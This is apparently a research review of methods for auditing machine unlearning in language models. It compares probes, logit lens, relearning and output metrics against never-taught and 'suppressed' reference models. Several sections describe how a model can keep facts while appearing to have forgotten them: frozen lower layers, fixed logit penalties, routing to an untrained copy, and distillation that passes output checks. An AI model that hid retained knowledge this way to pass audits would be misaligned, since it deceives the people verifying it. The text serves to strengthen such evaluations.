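*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) adds the missing case, a model that hides facts it is known to hold. Kaleem invented 156 people, each with a birth city chosen from 12 whose names are single tokens. The models should forget 48 of these people and retain 60, and the other 48 are controls that no model learns about. Guessing among the 12 cities would be right 8.3% of the time.

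There are three kinds of anchor, each built from both GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B (596 million parameters, 28 layers):

- The present anchor learned about the 48 people and the 60, and names the right city for all 48.
- The absent anchor is a never-taught reference. It trained for the same number of passes on the 60 people alone, and names the right city for the 48 only 2% to 6% of the time.
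- The suppressed anchor starts as the present anchor and goes through NPO with retain training, but only its top layers can change. On GPT-2 these are the last layer or the last three, and on Qwen3 the last layer or the last seven.

A hidden state depends only on the prompt and on the weights of the layers below it. If training starts at layer $k$, then for every prompt $x$

$$h^{\text{suppressed}}_{k-1}(x) = h^{\text{present}}_{k-1}(x)$$

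Just below layer $k$, the suppressed anchor encodes everything the present anchor does. Anyone with the old top layers could put them back into the suppressed anchor and recover the present anchor exactly.

This guarantees only that the frozen layers lost nothing. Fine-tuning could have stored the cities in the top layers, which unlearning then changed. That is unlikely, because the logit lens decodes the right city from the middle layers, well below the ones that changed.

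The present anchor also helps catch errors in the testing code. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-2 read padded prompts at shifted positions, so the present anchor's accuracy on the 48 people was measured as 38% instead of 100%. On an unlearned model, the same error would have looked like successful forgetting.

### Comparing models at the same point

A barely changed model and a wrecked one would give different results on almost any test, so Kaleem compares models only once they meet three conditions:

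- They name the right city for the forgotten people at most 15% of the time.
- They keep at least 80% of the present anchor's accuracy on the retained people.
- Their perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times the present anchor's.

Kaleem uses the earliest checkpoint that meets all three limits. The suppressed anchors met them easily, but few of the ordinary unlearning runs did. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs qualified, and RMU never brought accuracy on the forgotten people below 99%. On Qwen3, one NPO run met the original limits, and two more qualified only after Kaleem saw the first results and raised the perplexity limit to 1.35. One RMU run qualified at step 1,000, after Kaleem had raised its maximum training length from 600 steps to 1,500. Its accuracy of 14.9% and perplexity ratio of 1.195 were just inside the limits. No gradient difference run qualified. The findings about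 unlearning methods therefore rest on six models, five unlearned with NPO and one with RMU.

### Which tests detect the suppressed anchors

Each test scores every forgotten person, and the AUROC compares a model's 48 scores with those of the never-taught reference. A value near 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two models, and a value below 0.5 means the model's scores tend to be lower than the reference's.

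| Test | Suppressed anchors, GPT-2 | Suppressed anchors, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training questions | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Accuracy on paraphrased questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

Other never-taught models, trained with different random seeds, scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on the first four tests. Kaleem ran relearning on only one never-taught model, so the last row has no comparison across seeds.

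Kaleem chose checkpoints at which the models had stopped answering the training questions, so the result for those questions partly follows from the selection. The paraphrases are better evidence because Kaleem did not use them to choose checkpoints. They show that a model can retain all the facts and still fail to answer reworded questions. However, the paraphrases also name the person and ask for the city, so they are much closer to the training questions than the adversarial and name-free probes in earlier sections.

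The probes are tested on people left out of their training, so they cannot succeed by memorizing each person's label. The relearning test trains the model on half of the forgotten people, measures accuracy on the other half, and compares the result with that of training on people the model never learned about. It is the weakest of the three tests that worked, with an AUROC of 0.65, which means that a suppressed anchor scores higher than the reference in only about two pairs out of three.

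### Probes and relearning disagree

On Qwen3, the tests that detected the suppressed anchors disagree about the unlearned models:

| Test | NPO, three runs | RMU, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 21 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Both methods score close to the never-taught level on the probes, but both models relearn faster than the reference. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to the learned solution even when the hidden states no longer carry a linear signal. A little training could then restore the facts. The probes may also have missed something, because they read only the last token of the prompt and each trained on about 36 people, or three per city, which is a small sample for finding a faint pattern.

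For RMU, the disagreement may depend mostly on which layers Kaleem probed. This version of RMU changes only layers 18 to 20. As in a suppressed anchor, the layers below are identical to the present anchor's, so they still hold whatever they encoded about the cities, and a probe at layer 17 would have given the same result as on the present anchor. Kaleem probed layer 21 and the last layer, both above the edit. The logit lens, which also covers lower layers, shows a partial trace.

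The evidence that NPO leaves the facts in place is weaker than Kaleem suggests by describing relearning as "much faster". With 48 people on each side, two models that both lacked the facts would typically score between about 0.38 and 0.62 by chance, so 0.58 to 0.61 is not clearly different from 0.5. The GPT-2 runs are also above 0.5, at 0.69 and 0.61. The evidence is stronger because all five NPO runs are above 0.5, but runs on the same model share a reference, so they aren't independent.

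Kaleem also reports average gains on a scale where 0 is the never-taught reference and 1 is the present anchor. The present anchor makes a poor upper end because it already answers every question and so has little to gain from relearning. NPO's scores of 0.70 to 0.84 on Qwen3 therefore sound more decisive than they are. RMU scores 3.2, far above the scale's upper end. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the two anchors barely differ.

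### Pushing the answer below the level of ignorance

A model that never learned where someone was born should not assign the true city an especially low probability. Kaleem's reference models, which were never taught the birthplaces, assign it an average log-probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 nats on Qwen3. Each nat is a factor of about 2.7, so −9.0 nats means a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Every unlearned model assigns the true city a far lower probability, which Kaleem calls over-suppression. Their AUROCs are all between 0.10 and 0.17.

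Some of this drop is general damage. The 48 control people show how much, because no model ever learned about them and there was nothing to unlearn. Subtracting their drop from that of the forgotten people leaves the part specific to forgetting:

| Model | Forgotten people, vs reference (nats) | Control people, vs reference | Specific to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed anchors | −36.8, −18.6 | −14.1, −10.0 | −22.7, −8.6 |
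| GPT-2, NPO | −23.7, −26.5 | −15.9, −16.8 | −7.8, −9.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed anchors | −57.7 to −60.8 | −13.4 to −21.4 | −38.8 to −44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO | −23.2 to −46.1 | −10.0 to −14.6 | −13.2 to −31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −7.8 | −1.2 | −6.7 |

On GPT-2, about two thirds of NPO's drop is general damage. Nearly all of RMU's drop is specific to the forgotten people. The specific part is clearly below zero for every model, and even RMU's specific drop of 6.7 nats makes the true city about 800 times less likely.

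Over-suppression can reveal that someone asked for a person to be forgotten, but it may not reveal the fact itself. The model has probably made all the cities less likely for these people. If it had pushed down only the true city, you could find the answer by looking for the least likely one. But one of GPT-2's suppressed anchors, which gives the true city an average of −46 nats, still ranks it above the other cities in 14.6% of prompts, more often than guessing would. Kaleem doesn't report how often the true city comes last, which would settle this.

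Kaleem calls this the least demanding test in the study, because it needs only output probabilities. It also needs a matched reference model that was never taught the facts, which nobody has for a real celebrity. A low log-probability shows only that the model differs from one that never learned the facts. A method that removed the facts completely and also lowered the answers' probabilities would give the same result, and Kaleem didn't apply this test to a model known to have had the facts removed.

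*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) looks for traces in a model's outputs by training a classifier to recognise unlearned models. It reports that a classifier trained on responses about the forgotten topic detected models unlearned with NPO more than 97% of the time, even from responses on unrelated topics. RMU left fainter traces, and a classifier trained only on general text could not detect them reliably.

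### A gap of 2.8 nats in the other direction

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction, though Kaleem writes that it found the same gap of about 2.8 nats. The paper measures loss, which is the negative of log-probability. Its unlearned models had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, so they gave those facts about 17 times the probability that a model that never learned them would. Yang and Yeung interpret this as surviving knowledge.

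They trained nine small models on invented facts, with five random seeds each, and produced 820 unlearned versions. A common test compares such versions' outputs with the reference's on the wordings used in training. The gap of 2.82 nats was measured on models that passed this test, using wordings that had not appeared in any training. So an unlearned model can match one that never learned the facts on familiar questions and still retain the answers to rephrased ones.

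Yang and Yeung do report over-suppression elsewhere in the paper. Gradient ascent and NPO often pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's. Methods that steer the model back towards its state before it learned the facts came about twice as close to the reference.

The proposed test compares forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned. For each fact, it takes the unlearned model's loss minus the loss of the base model, which had learned neither kind. If a rank test shows that these differences are lower for the forgotten facts, the unlearned model still holds some knowledge of them.

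The test can be useless if there are too few facts to compare. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, the smallest p-value the rank test can produce is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 models at a time, so after correcting for multiple tests they needed a p-value of at most 0.0025. The test therefore rejected none of the 820 models, regardless of how much they retained. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 models. Adding these facts takes little work because they need no further training.

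The never-learned facts also have to be as hard to guess as the forgotten ones. The facts about the fictional authors in TOFU don't meet this condition. They are fairly predictable even for a model that never saw them, with a loss of 0.5 to 2, while the new questions used for comparison have a loss of about 8. The test then rejected every unlearned model, because unlearning could not make the facts about the authors as hard to predict as the answers to the new questions.

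### Other ways to hide a fact

Freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide knowledge, and a test that detects it may miss others. Yang and Yeung built two more kinds of suppressed model and ran their tests on them in 45 settings, one for each combination of model and seed:

| Model | What it holds | Passed the rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Present anchor | All the facts | 0 of 45 |
| Never-taught reference | None of the forgotten facts | 44 of 45 |
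| Fixed penalty on the answers | All the facts, with 10 subtracted from the logits of the answers | 28 of 45 |
| Router | All the facts, but an untrained copy answers any prompt that names a forgotten subject | 10 of 45 |

The penalty is the more worrying case. The rank test detects only answers that are too likely, so it misses answers that are too unlikely. Yang and Yeung added other output checks, including one that the loss is close to the reference's, but the penalised model still passed every check in 12 settings. In those settings, the penalty happened to make the answers about as likely as they would be for a model that didn't know them.

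Such a model would probably pass Kaleem's log-probability test too. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a model to match a never-taught model's outputs almost perfectly, and that model might also pass. It still relearned the forgotten material significantly faster than the never-taught model did. Over-suppression is therefore a side effect of particular unlearning methods, and a developer could train it away without removing the facts.

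Yang and Yeung's never-taught reference also showed that their original pass marks were wrong. These required a loss of at most 0.5 on retained facts and set a similar limit on the damage left after relearning. The never-taught reference met all the conditions in only one of 45 settings. Even the present anchor, which had learned the retained facts and forgotten nothing, met the limit on retained facts in only four. Almost no unlearned model passed because the limits were too strict.

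### A rule based on drift

An earlier version of Kaleem's study counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if the hidden states for them moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the control people. Mahmood and colleagues use a similar measure and report a ratio of 5.9 for ERUF.

Kaleem tried the rule on LEACE, a formula that edits hidden states so that no linear probe can recover a chosen property from them. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this, so a rule based on large movements is likely to miss the edit.

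| Case | Known or measured contents | GPT-2 ratio | Qwen3 ratio | Passes the 1.5 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | No linear information about the city | 1.08–1.40 | 1.45 in lower layers, 1.56–1.83 from layer 21 up | Only in Qwen3's upper layers |
| Suppressed anchor, last layer trained | All the facts | – | 1.60 at the last layer | Yes |
| NPO | Probes near the never-taught level | 1.04–1.33 | 1.04–1.24 | No |
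| RMU | Probes near the never-taught level, with fast relearning | – | 2.9–3.4 | Yes |

The rule rejects a removal known to have worked and accepts a model that still holds every fact. On GPT-2, it also rejects the never-taught reference model, whose ratio is 1.02 to 1.26.

LEACE is a limited example of removal, because it edits hidden states instead of weights and may leave information that a non-linear probe could read. After LEACE, Kaleem's probes scored 0% at every layer, although guessing would give about 8%. The below-chance score is probably a side effect of holding people out, as with Rupa and Andy's probe, which got every held-out text wrong.

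*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a more complete known removal, retraining models without the target data. It then examines whether a test can tell this deletion from the deletion of other data.

### Retained, forgotten or never learned

The anchor studies use small models and a few simple facts. Kaleem's facts have single-token answers, and Yang and Yeung taught each model only four facts to forget. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of 1,000 invented actors and directors, with 20 facts each, in five languages. It also includes a reference model taught only about the retained people. The table gives results for unlearning whole people from Llama 3.2 1B. The scores are SacreBLEU, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

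| Model | Retained people | Forgotten people | Never-seen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 | 79.5 | 29.0 |
| Never-taught reference | 86.3 | 29.2 | 28.6 |
| Further training on retained people only | 92.5 | 81.7 | 29.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Gradient difference | 91.1 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| KL minimisation | 75.2 | 38.1 | 28.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 92.3 | 0.1 | 19.7 |

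The ignorant reference model scores about 29, because even a wrong answer shares some wording with the right one. Preference optimisation, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, scores almost zero. Savelli and colleagues call its refusals a "telltale sign" that the model had been trained on these people, since the reference model invents an answer instead. By this measure, KL minimisation (gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the outputs on retained people) comes closer to ignorance without collapsing. But one of the answers that they count as successful forgetting still has the right birth year. It gives 18 January 1987 for a woman born on 21 March 1987, while the reference model guessed 1984.

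The same team used FAME for a competition at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Entrants received unlearned models and questions about invented people, and had to decide whether each person was retained, forgotten or never in the training data (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026, *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*). The F1 score for a category combines what share of its members a method finds with how often the method is right when it names that category. Macro-F1 is the average of the three categories' F1 scores.

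About 64% of the people were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never seen. A method that guesses at random in these proportions has an expected F1 equal to each category's share, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.333. The winning entry barely did better:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Retained | Forgotten | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "retained" | 0.260 | 0.780 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisers' baseline, 1B models | 0.281 | 0.769 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
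| Guessing in proportion | 0.333 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Winning entry, 1B models | 0.343 | 0.667 | 0.172 | 0.190 |
| Winning entry, 3B models | 0.356 | 0.674 | 0.177 | 0.218 |

An F1 of 0.67 is close to what guessing gives for a category that contains 64% of the people, so it is weak support for Savelli and colleagues' conclusion that retained information is comparatively easy to identify. When entrants had to classify single facts instead of whole people, the winning scores were 0.335 and 0.334, no better than guessing.

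Access to the models' internals did not help much. Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, trained a classifier on hidden states from the last four layers and validated it on people absent from its training data. Its F1 for forgotten people was between 0.05 and 0.10. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, used statistics of the output logits and reached 0.318 and 0.328 overall, which is better than the organisers' baseline but no better than guessing.

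The entrants had a harder job than someone running the tests in earlier sections, so these results don't show that those tests are useless. The entrants had the questions but not the correct answers, so they couldn't check whether a model was right or how much probability it gave the correct answer, whereas all of Kaleem's tests use the true city. They also had no reference model that had never been taught the facts to compare against.

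Another difficulty is that SVELA's labels record what the developers tried to make the model forget, whether or not they succeeded. In the FAME results, further training on the retained people left the score for "forgotten" people at 81.7, slightly above the original 79.5. A test that found information about these people still in the model would be correct, but SVELA would count it as an error. Yassine and colleagues suggest that their scores are low because unlearning made forgotten people look like people who were never in the training data. That can't explain low scores on models like this one, which still contain the information.

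Preference optimisation should have been easy to spot, at least on the 1B model. The model trained this way refuses nearly every question about forgotten people but answers questions about retained ones. If SVELA's models resemble those in FAME, searching their answers for "I don't know" would find most of the forgotten people, along with some of the never-seen ones. The classifier from Yassine's team, which uses the hidden states for the question rather than the model's answer, reached an F1 of only 0.099 on this method. So at least part of the failure came from the entrants' tests rather than a lack of evidence in the models.

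## How to weigh results that agree and results that conflict

Passing a second test strengthens a claim of forgetting only if a model that passed the first test but still held the facts would probably fail the second. Kaleem's suppressed anchors, for example, do badly on both the training questions and the paraphrased ones, so an unlearned model's poor score on the second set adds little evidence of forgetting to its poor score on the first. A linear probe usually detects the suppressed facts, so a probe that finds nothing adds much more.

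Tests that share a weakness tend to be wrong together. If two tests search the answers for the same keywords, both can miss a leak that uses a word not on the list. A test that the original model nearly passes before unlearning adds little evidence, because the unlearned model was likely to pass it anyway.

### Eight tests on one model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to combine many tests. Of the 17 earlier works they surveyed, only one had tried to bring knowledge back by fine-tuning, and two had looked for it inside the model. They ran eight tests on Who's Harry Potter (WHP), a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with Familiarity, a score based on GPT-4's ratings of how well a model completes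 Harry Potter passages. WHP's Familiarity was 77% lower than the original model's.

Four of the eight tests measured Familiarity under new conditions: prompts in Spanish and Russian, jailbreak prompts, Harry Potter text in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the books. WHP scored below the original model in all four, but a model that had only learned to avoid Harry Potter terms would also score low. The four results therefore don't separately confirm unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich trained WHP on passages in which generic words replaced those terms, and completions that use the terms get higher Familiarity scores.

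Lynch's team got different results when they scored the model another way. WHP did slightly better than the original model on short-answer trivia questions and nearly as well on two-option questions. For the easy two-option questions, linear probes found the right answer equally often in both models.

Some of the eight tests were weaker than others. The original model also did badly in Spanish and Russian, so the translated prompts could show little about unlearning. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought WHP's Familiarity close to the original model's, but a model also learns about Harry Potter from that much text. Lynch's team had no reference model that had never been taught the books. Without one, they could not separate new learning from recovery, or tell how often a probe could pick the more plausible of two options without any knowledge of the books.

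The remaining tests measured what WHP's training had achieved and what it had damaged. The training lowered Familiarity more than simply telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. It also lowered Familiarity with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films.

### What ERUF's tests have in common

Mahmood and colleagues call their results for ERUF "convergent evidence". Most of the tests behind this phrase overlap heavily:

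| Test | Subjects | Model | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-free audit | 11 musicians | Llama 3.1 8B | Aliases, keywords, token probability |
| Adversarial probes | The same 11 | Llama 3.1 8B | Aliases, keywords, token probability |
| RWKU-style probes | The same 11 | Llama 3.1 8B | Aliases, keywords, token probability |
| Hidden-state drift | The same 11 | Llama 3.1 8B | Angle between hidden states |
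| TOFU | 20 invented authors | Llama 2 7B | Truth ratios, compared with a never-taught reference |

The first three tests share alias and keyword lists, and all three include prompts with an alias. The name-free audit and the adversarial probes also share descriptions, relation clues, masked names and mixed queries. If a keyword list misses the words a model would use to describe Arijit Singh, for example, all three tests will understate what the model reveals about him.

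In the first version of the paper, only four of the nine models met the conditions for Type I, the label for "true erasure". Llama 3.1 8B was one of those four, and most of the later tests used it alone, so they provide little evidence about the five models that didn't meet the conditions.

The original model nearly passed one of the RWKU-style tests, the membership-inference test, before unlearning. This test distinguishes texts about the forgotten subjects from matched texts by how well the model predicts their least likely words. With 154 texts of each kind, the AUROC fell from 0.565 to 0.514 after unlearning. Chance alone could move a score based on so few texts by about 0.06 in either direction, so there was hardly any signal to remove.

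ERUF lowers the probability of the subject's tokens in all three prompt tests, by 73% in the name-free audit, about two thirds in the adversarial probes, and 48% in the RWKU-style probes. Because the size of the drop varies this much, the percentage from any one test would be a poor guide to the drop on other prompts.

The results that agree support the claim that ERUF makes Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to name or describe these 11 musicians. This holds even with wordings that differ from ERUF's training prompts, which is evidence that ERUF did more than block its own templates. The results are much weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because a model that had learned to avoid these musicians could produce the same results. The TOFU result is the most independent support for the method because it comes from different subjects, another model and another kind of score, but it doesn't support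 the claims about these musicians.

Mahmood's team has narrowed its claims since the first version of the paper, whose title included "Knowledge-Signature Erasure". In that version, a figure caption describes the targeted knowledge as "completely removed from the model weight", and the definition of Type I states that the model has no residual capability. The team had run each model only once and had not tested adversarial recovery. The current title uses "Entity-Signature Erasure" instead, and the team now reports more tests and treats the hidden-state results as additional evidence that it doesn't use to assign the labels. This is an improvement, but "erasure" is still a stronger word than the tests justify.

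The current version also acknowledges that ERUF can suppress answers about related musicians who were not targets. This weakens the case for selective forgetting, because a model that had become less likely to discuss any musician would also do well on all three prompt tests. A useful check would be to ask the model the same questions about non-target musicians, such as Rihanna, and compare the drop in correct answers with the drop for Beyoncé.

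### Combining three results

An example with invented numbers shows how much each result should count. Suppose a model either lacks the facts ("absent") or still holds them without expressing them ("hidden"), and both are equally likely before testing. The model passes a test if the tester finds no sign of the facts.

| Test | Pass rate if absent | Pass rate if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 97% | 95% |
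| Linear probe | 90% | 20% |
| Relearning | 90% | 15% |

If the tests are independent within each kind of model, the pass rates multiply. Dividing the product for absent models by the product for hidden ones gives the odds that the facts are absent after three passes:

$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.90}{0.95 \times 0.20 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7857}{0.0285} \approx 27.6$$

Odds of 27.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 96%. The same calculation gives the other rows below:

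| Results | Probability that the facts are absent |
|---|---|
| Passes direct questions, other tests not run | 51% |
| Passes direct questions and the probe, relearning not run | 82% |
| Passes all three | 96% |
| Passes direct questions and the probe, fails relearning | 35% |

Passing the direct questions barely changes the probability, because both kinds of model nearly always pass them. In the last row, the relearning failure outweighs both passes, including the one on the probe, because only 10% of absent models fail relearning, compared with 85% of hidden ones.

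The 96% figure assumes that the probe and relearning tests are independent. They might not be, since some models might hold the facts in a form that escapes both. Only 15% of models with hidden facts pass relearning, so at most 15% can pass both tests, compared with 3% under independence. In that worst case, a model that passes all three tests has an 85% probability of having lost the facts, instead of 96%.

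Dependence between the tests can also reverse a conclusion. In the same extreme case, three quarters of the hidden models that pass the probe also pass relearning, so a model that passes the probe but fails relearning is less likely to be a hidden one. The probability that its facts are absent rises from 35% to 65%. Testers therefore need to know how often hidden models pass both tests, as well as how often they pass each one.

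Real pass rates would have to come from anchors, and there are very few. Kaleem built five suppressed ones. Even if all five failed a test, the true pass rate for such models could plausibly be as high as 45%. If the rate were 45% for both the probe and relearning, three passes would give only an 80% probability that the entity had been unlearned, even if the tests were fully independent.

Two hypotheses may also be too few. Suppose the model could instead be badly damaged, and that this is as likely at the start as each of the other two possibilities. Suppose also that a damaged model passes the three tests 99%, 90% and 95% of the time because it can neither answer nor learn. The probability of clean absence after three passes would then be 47%. Passing a utility check that healthy models pass 95% of the time and damaged ones 5% would raise it to 91%. The model could also have lost half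 the facts and kept the rest, in which case the knowledge would be only partly absent.

If a model must pass every test, adding tests makes it more likely that a model that lacks the facts will fail. In the example, 21% of such models fail at least one test. With eight independent tests that each pass 90% of them, 57% would fail at least one. A single failure is therefore a reason to investigate, and how much it counts depends on how often models that were never taught the facts fail the same test.

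### Common patterns and what to test next

Conflicting results often point to a particular explanation, which the tester can then check:

| Pattern | Likely readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely names the entity, but the probability of its tokens is high | A refusal hides an answer that ranks just below it, or a ratio makes a tiny probability look large | Report the probabilities before and after unlearning, then sample each question many times |
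| The model fails direct questions but answers name-free ones | Unlearning blocked recall that starts from the name, or the clue gives the answer away | Give the same name-free questions to a never-taught reference |
| Probes are at the reference level, but the model relearns fast | The facts survive in a form or layer that the probe misses, or the retraining itself taught the answers | Probe the layers below the edit, and retrain the reference on the same facts |
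| Every score is low and utility is damaged | The model has collapsed, with or without the facts inside | Test an earlier checkpoint with better utility, and teach the model about a new invented person |
| Earlier targets return after a second round | The first round only suppressed them, the second adapter replaced the first, or the new training data contained the facts | Check which adapters are active, search the new data for the facts, and repeat the second round without the retain set |

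Low scores on several measures can agree and still be misleading. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model whose output became ungrammatical under gradient ascent. Its probability, ROUGE-L and truth-ratio scores were all 0.00, which would count as perfect forgetting on each measure. In another case, the three scores were also fairly low, at 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34, but the model had only rephrased the sensitive information. All three measures compare the model with particular wordings of the answer, so they can all miss the same information when it is reworded.

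Relearning tests don't all measure the same thing either. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods such as NPO generally hold up better when an attacker retrains the model on the forgotten topic, while methods that distort the hidden states hold up better when the retraining data is about something else. Running only one kind of retraining could therefore favour one family of methods.

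Recovering a fact that the model could not have guessed outweighs many passed tests. In the example above, suppose such a recovery happens with 30% of models that hide the knowledge and 0.1% of models that lack it. A single recovery would then lower the probability of absence from 96% to 8%.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Before weighing two scores against each other, it helps to know how reliable each one is. Dorna and colleagues rated their 12 metrics on robustness and on faithfulness, their term for how well a metric separates models that have the knowledge from models that lack it.

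To test a metric's robustness, Dorna's team took unlearned models whose scores on that metric indicated forgetting, excluded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility, and changed the rest in two ways. They stored the weights at lower precision (quantization), which should not bring facts back, and they retrained the models on the forget set. If an unlearned model had really forgotten, its score should rise no faster during retraining than that of a reference model that was never taught the forget set. If the reference gains 0.3 and the unlearned model gains 0.6, the relearning score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

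Lee and colleagues later changed the formulas. The original quantization score penalises a metric only when it shows knowledge returning. If ROUGE rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after quantization, the metric gets 0.5, but if ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2 it gets a perfect 1, even if the fall only reflects worse writing. With $m$ for the value before quantization and $m'$ for the value after, the new formula treats both changes alike:

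$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

Both cases now score 0.67. Lee's team made a similar change to the relearning score. Some metrics dropped a long way:

| Metric | Faithfulness (Dorna) | Relearning (Dorna) | Overall (Dorna) | Overall (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
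| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Extraction strength measures how little of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. It was the best output metric in both studies. Unlearned models often pass on the truth ratio but then relearn quickly, so a high forget quality warrants caution.

The two studies tested different sets of unlearned models, so the new formulas may not explain all of the changes. Lee's team also designed the rule that ranked its own metric, UDS, first with a score of 0.95. The logit lens, which the team did not invent, came second with 0.90, so UDS is not the only evidence for the advantage of looking inside the model.

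The best metric also depends on the setting. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied a similar evaluation to 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure overlap in wording, ranked first and second, although ROUGE had been mediocre in the text-only studies. The membership-inference score Min-K%++ ranked last, as it had for Dorna's team.

Changing the metric can change which unlearning method looks best. *Unlearning That Lasts* replaced ROUGE with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct, which changed both the gaps between methods and their ranking on RWKU. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) changed the data instead, computing seven metrics on the forget set and on generated substitutes for it. The verdicts were inconsistent across three datasets, three models and two unlearning methods. Testers who use this approach should also score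 the substitutes on a reference model that was never taught the material, because some substitutes may be easier to predict even without that training.

An audit should report separate scores even if it also gives a total, because the ranking of methods can depend on how the scores are combined. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a reference model that was never taught the data scored only 0.31. SimNPO scored 0.32, much closer to the reference, and came first overall because the ranking also counted utility and how hard it was to detect that the model had seen the data. Other ways of combining the scores produced very different rankings.

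### What to settle before the audit

Testers who choose the rules after seeing the results can usually find a set of tests that a model passes. Testers should therefore write down the main choices in advance and report any changes. Kaleem, for example, marked the models selected under the relaxed perplexity limit.

Testers should choose the reference model first, because many of the other choices depend on it. For invented people, it should be a model that was never taught about them, preferably trained with several random seeds. For real people, testers usually have to use substitutes such as made-up names, and the report should explain which claims these can't support. Kaleem also recommends reporting at least one test of the hidden states and one of recovery, alongside the model's answers.

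Thresholds need to be tested on the reference first. Yang and Yeung found that the reference failed their original limits, so they set new ones that allow for the damage unlearning causes, and fixed them before the final analysis. Under the new limits, they certified a model in about a third of the settings and selected none in the others. An audit needs a third verdict, "uncertified", for cases like these, where the evidence is too weak to pass or fail a model.

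The number of prompts should depend on the leak rate that the audit is meant to rule out. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 independent prompts with no leaks, about five times as many as ruling out 5%. The report should give the counts for each person and each kind of question, because 299 prompts spread over ten people provide much weaker evidence about any one of them.

Testers should also fix the search effort in advance. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports the highest accuracy among its jailbreak methods, which makes sense because an attacker needs only one that works. But the highest of many scores is partly luck. If a model guesses independently on 100 four-option questions under each of ten attacks, the best attack will score about 32% on average, even though guessing is right only 25% of the time. Testers should therefore run the same search on the reference.

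Utility and locality need separate limits because a model can keep its general knowledge and still lose what it knew about a forgotten person's colleagues. For this reason, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds questions close to the boundary of the forgotten topic. Testers have to decide in advance where that boundary lies. If Stephen King is the target, the model should still know who Peter Straub is. But the two men wrote *The Talisman* together, so testers have to decide whether the model may still name both authors.
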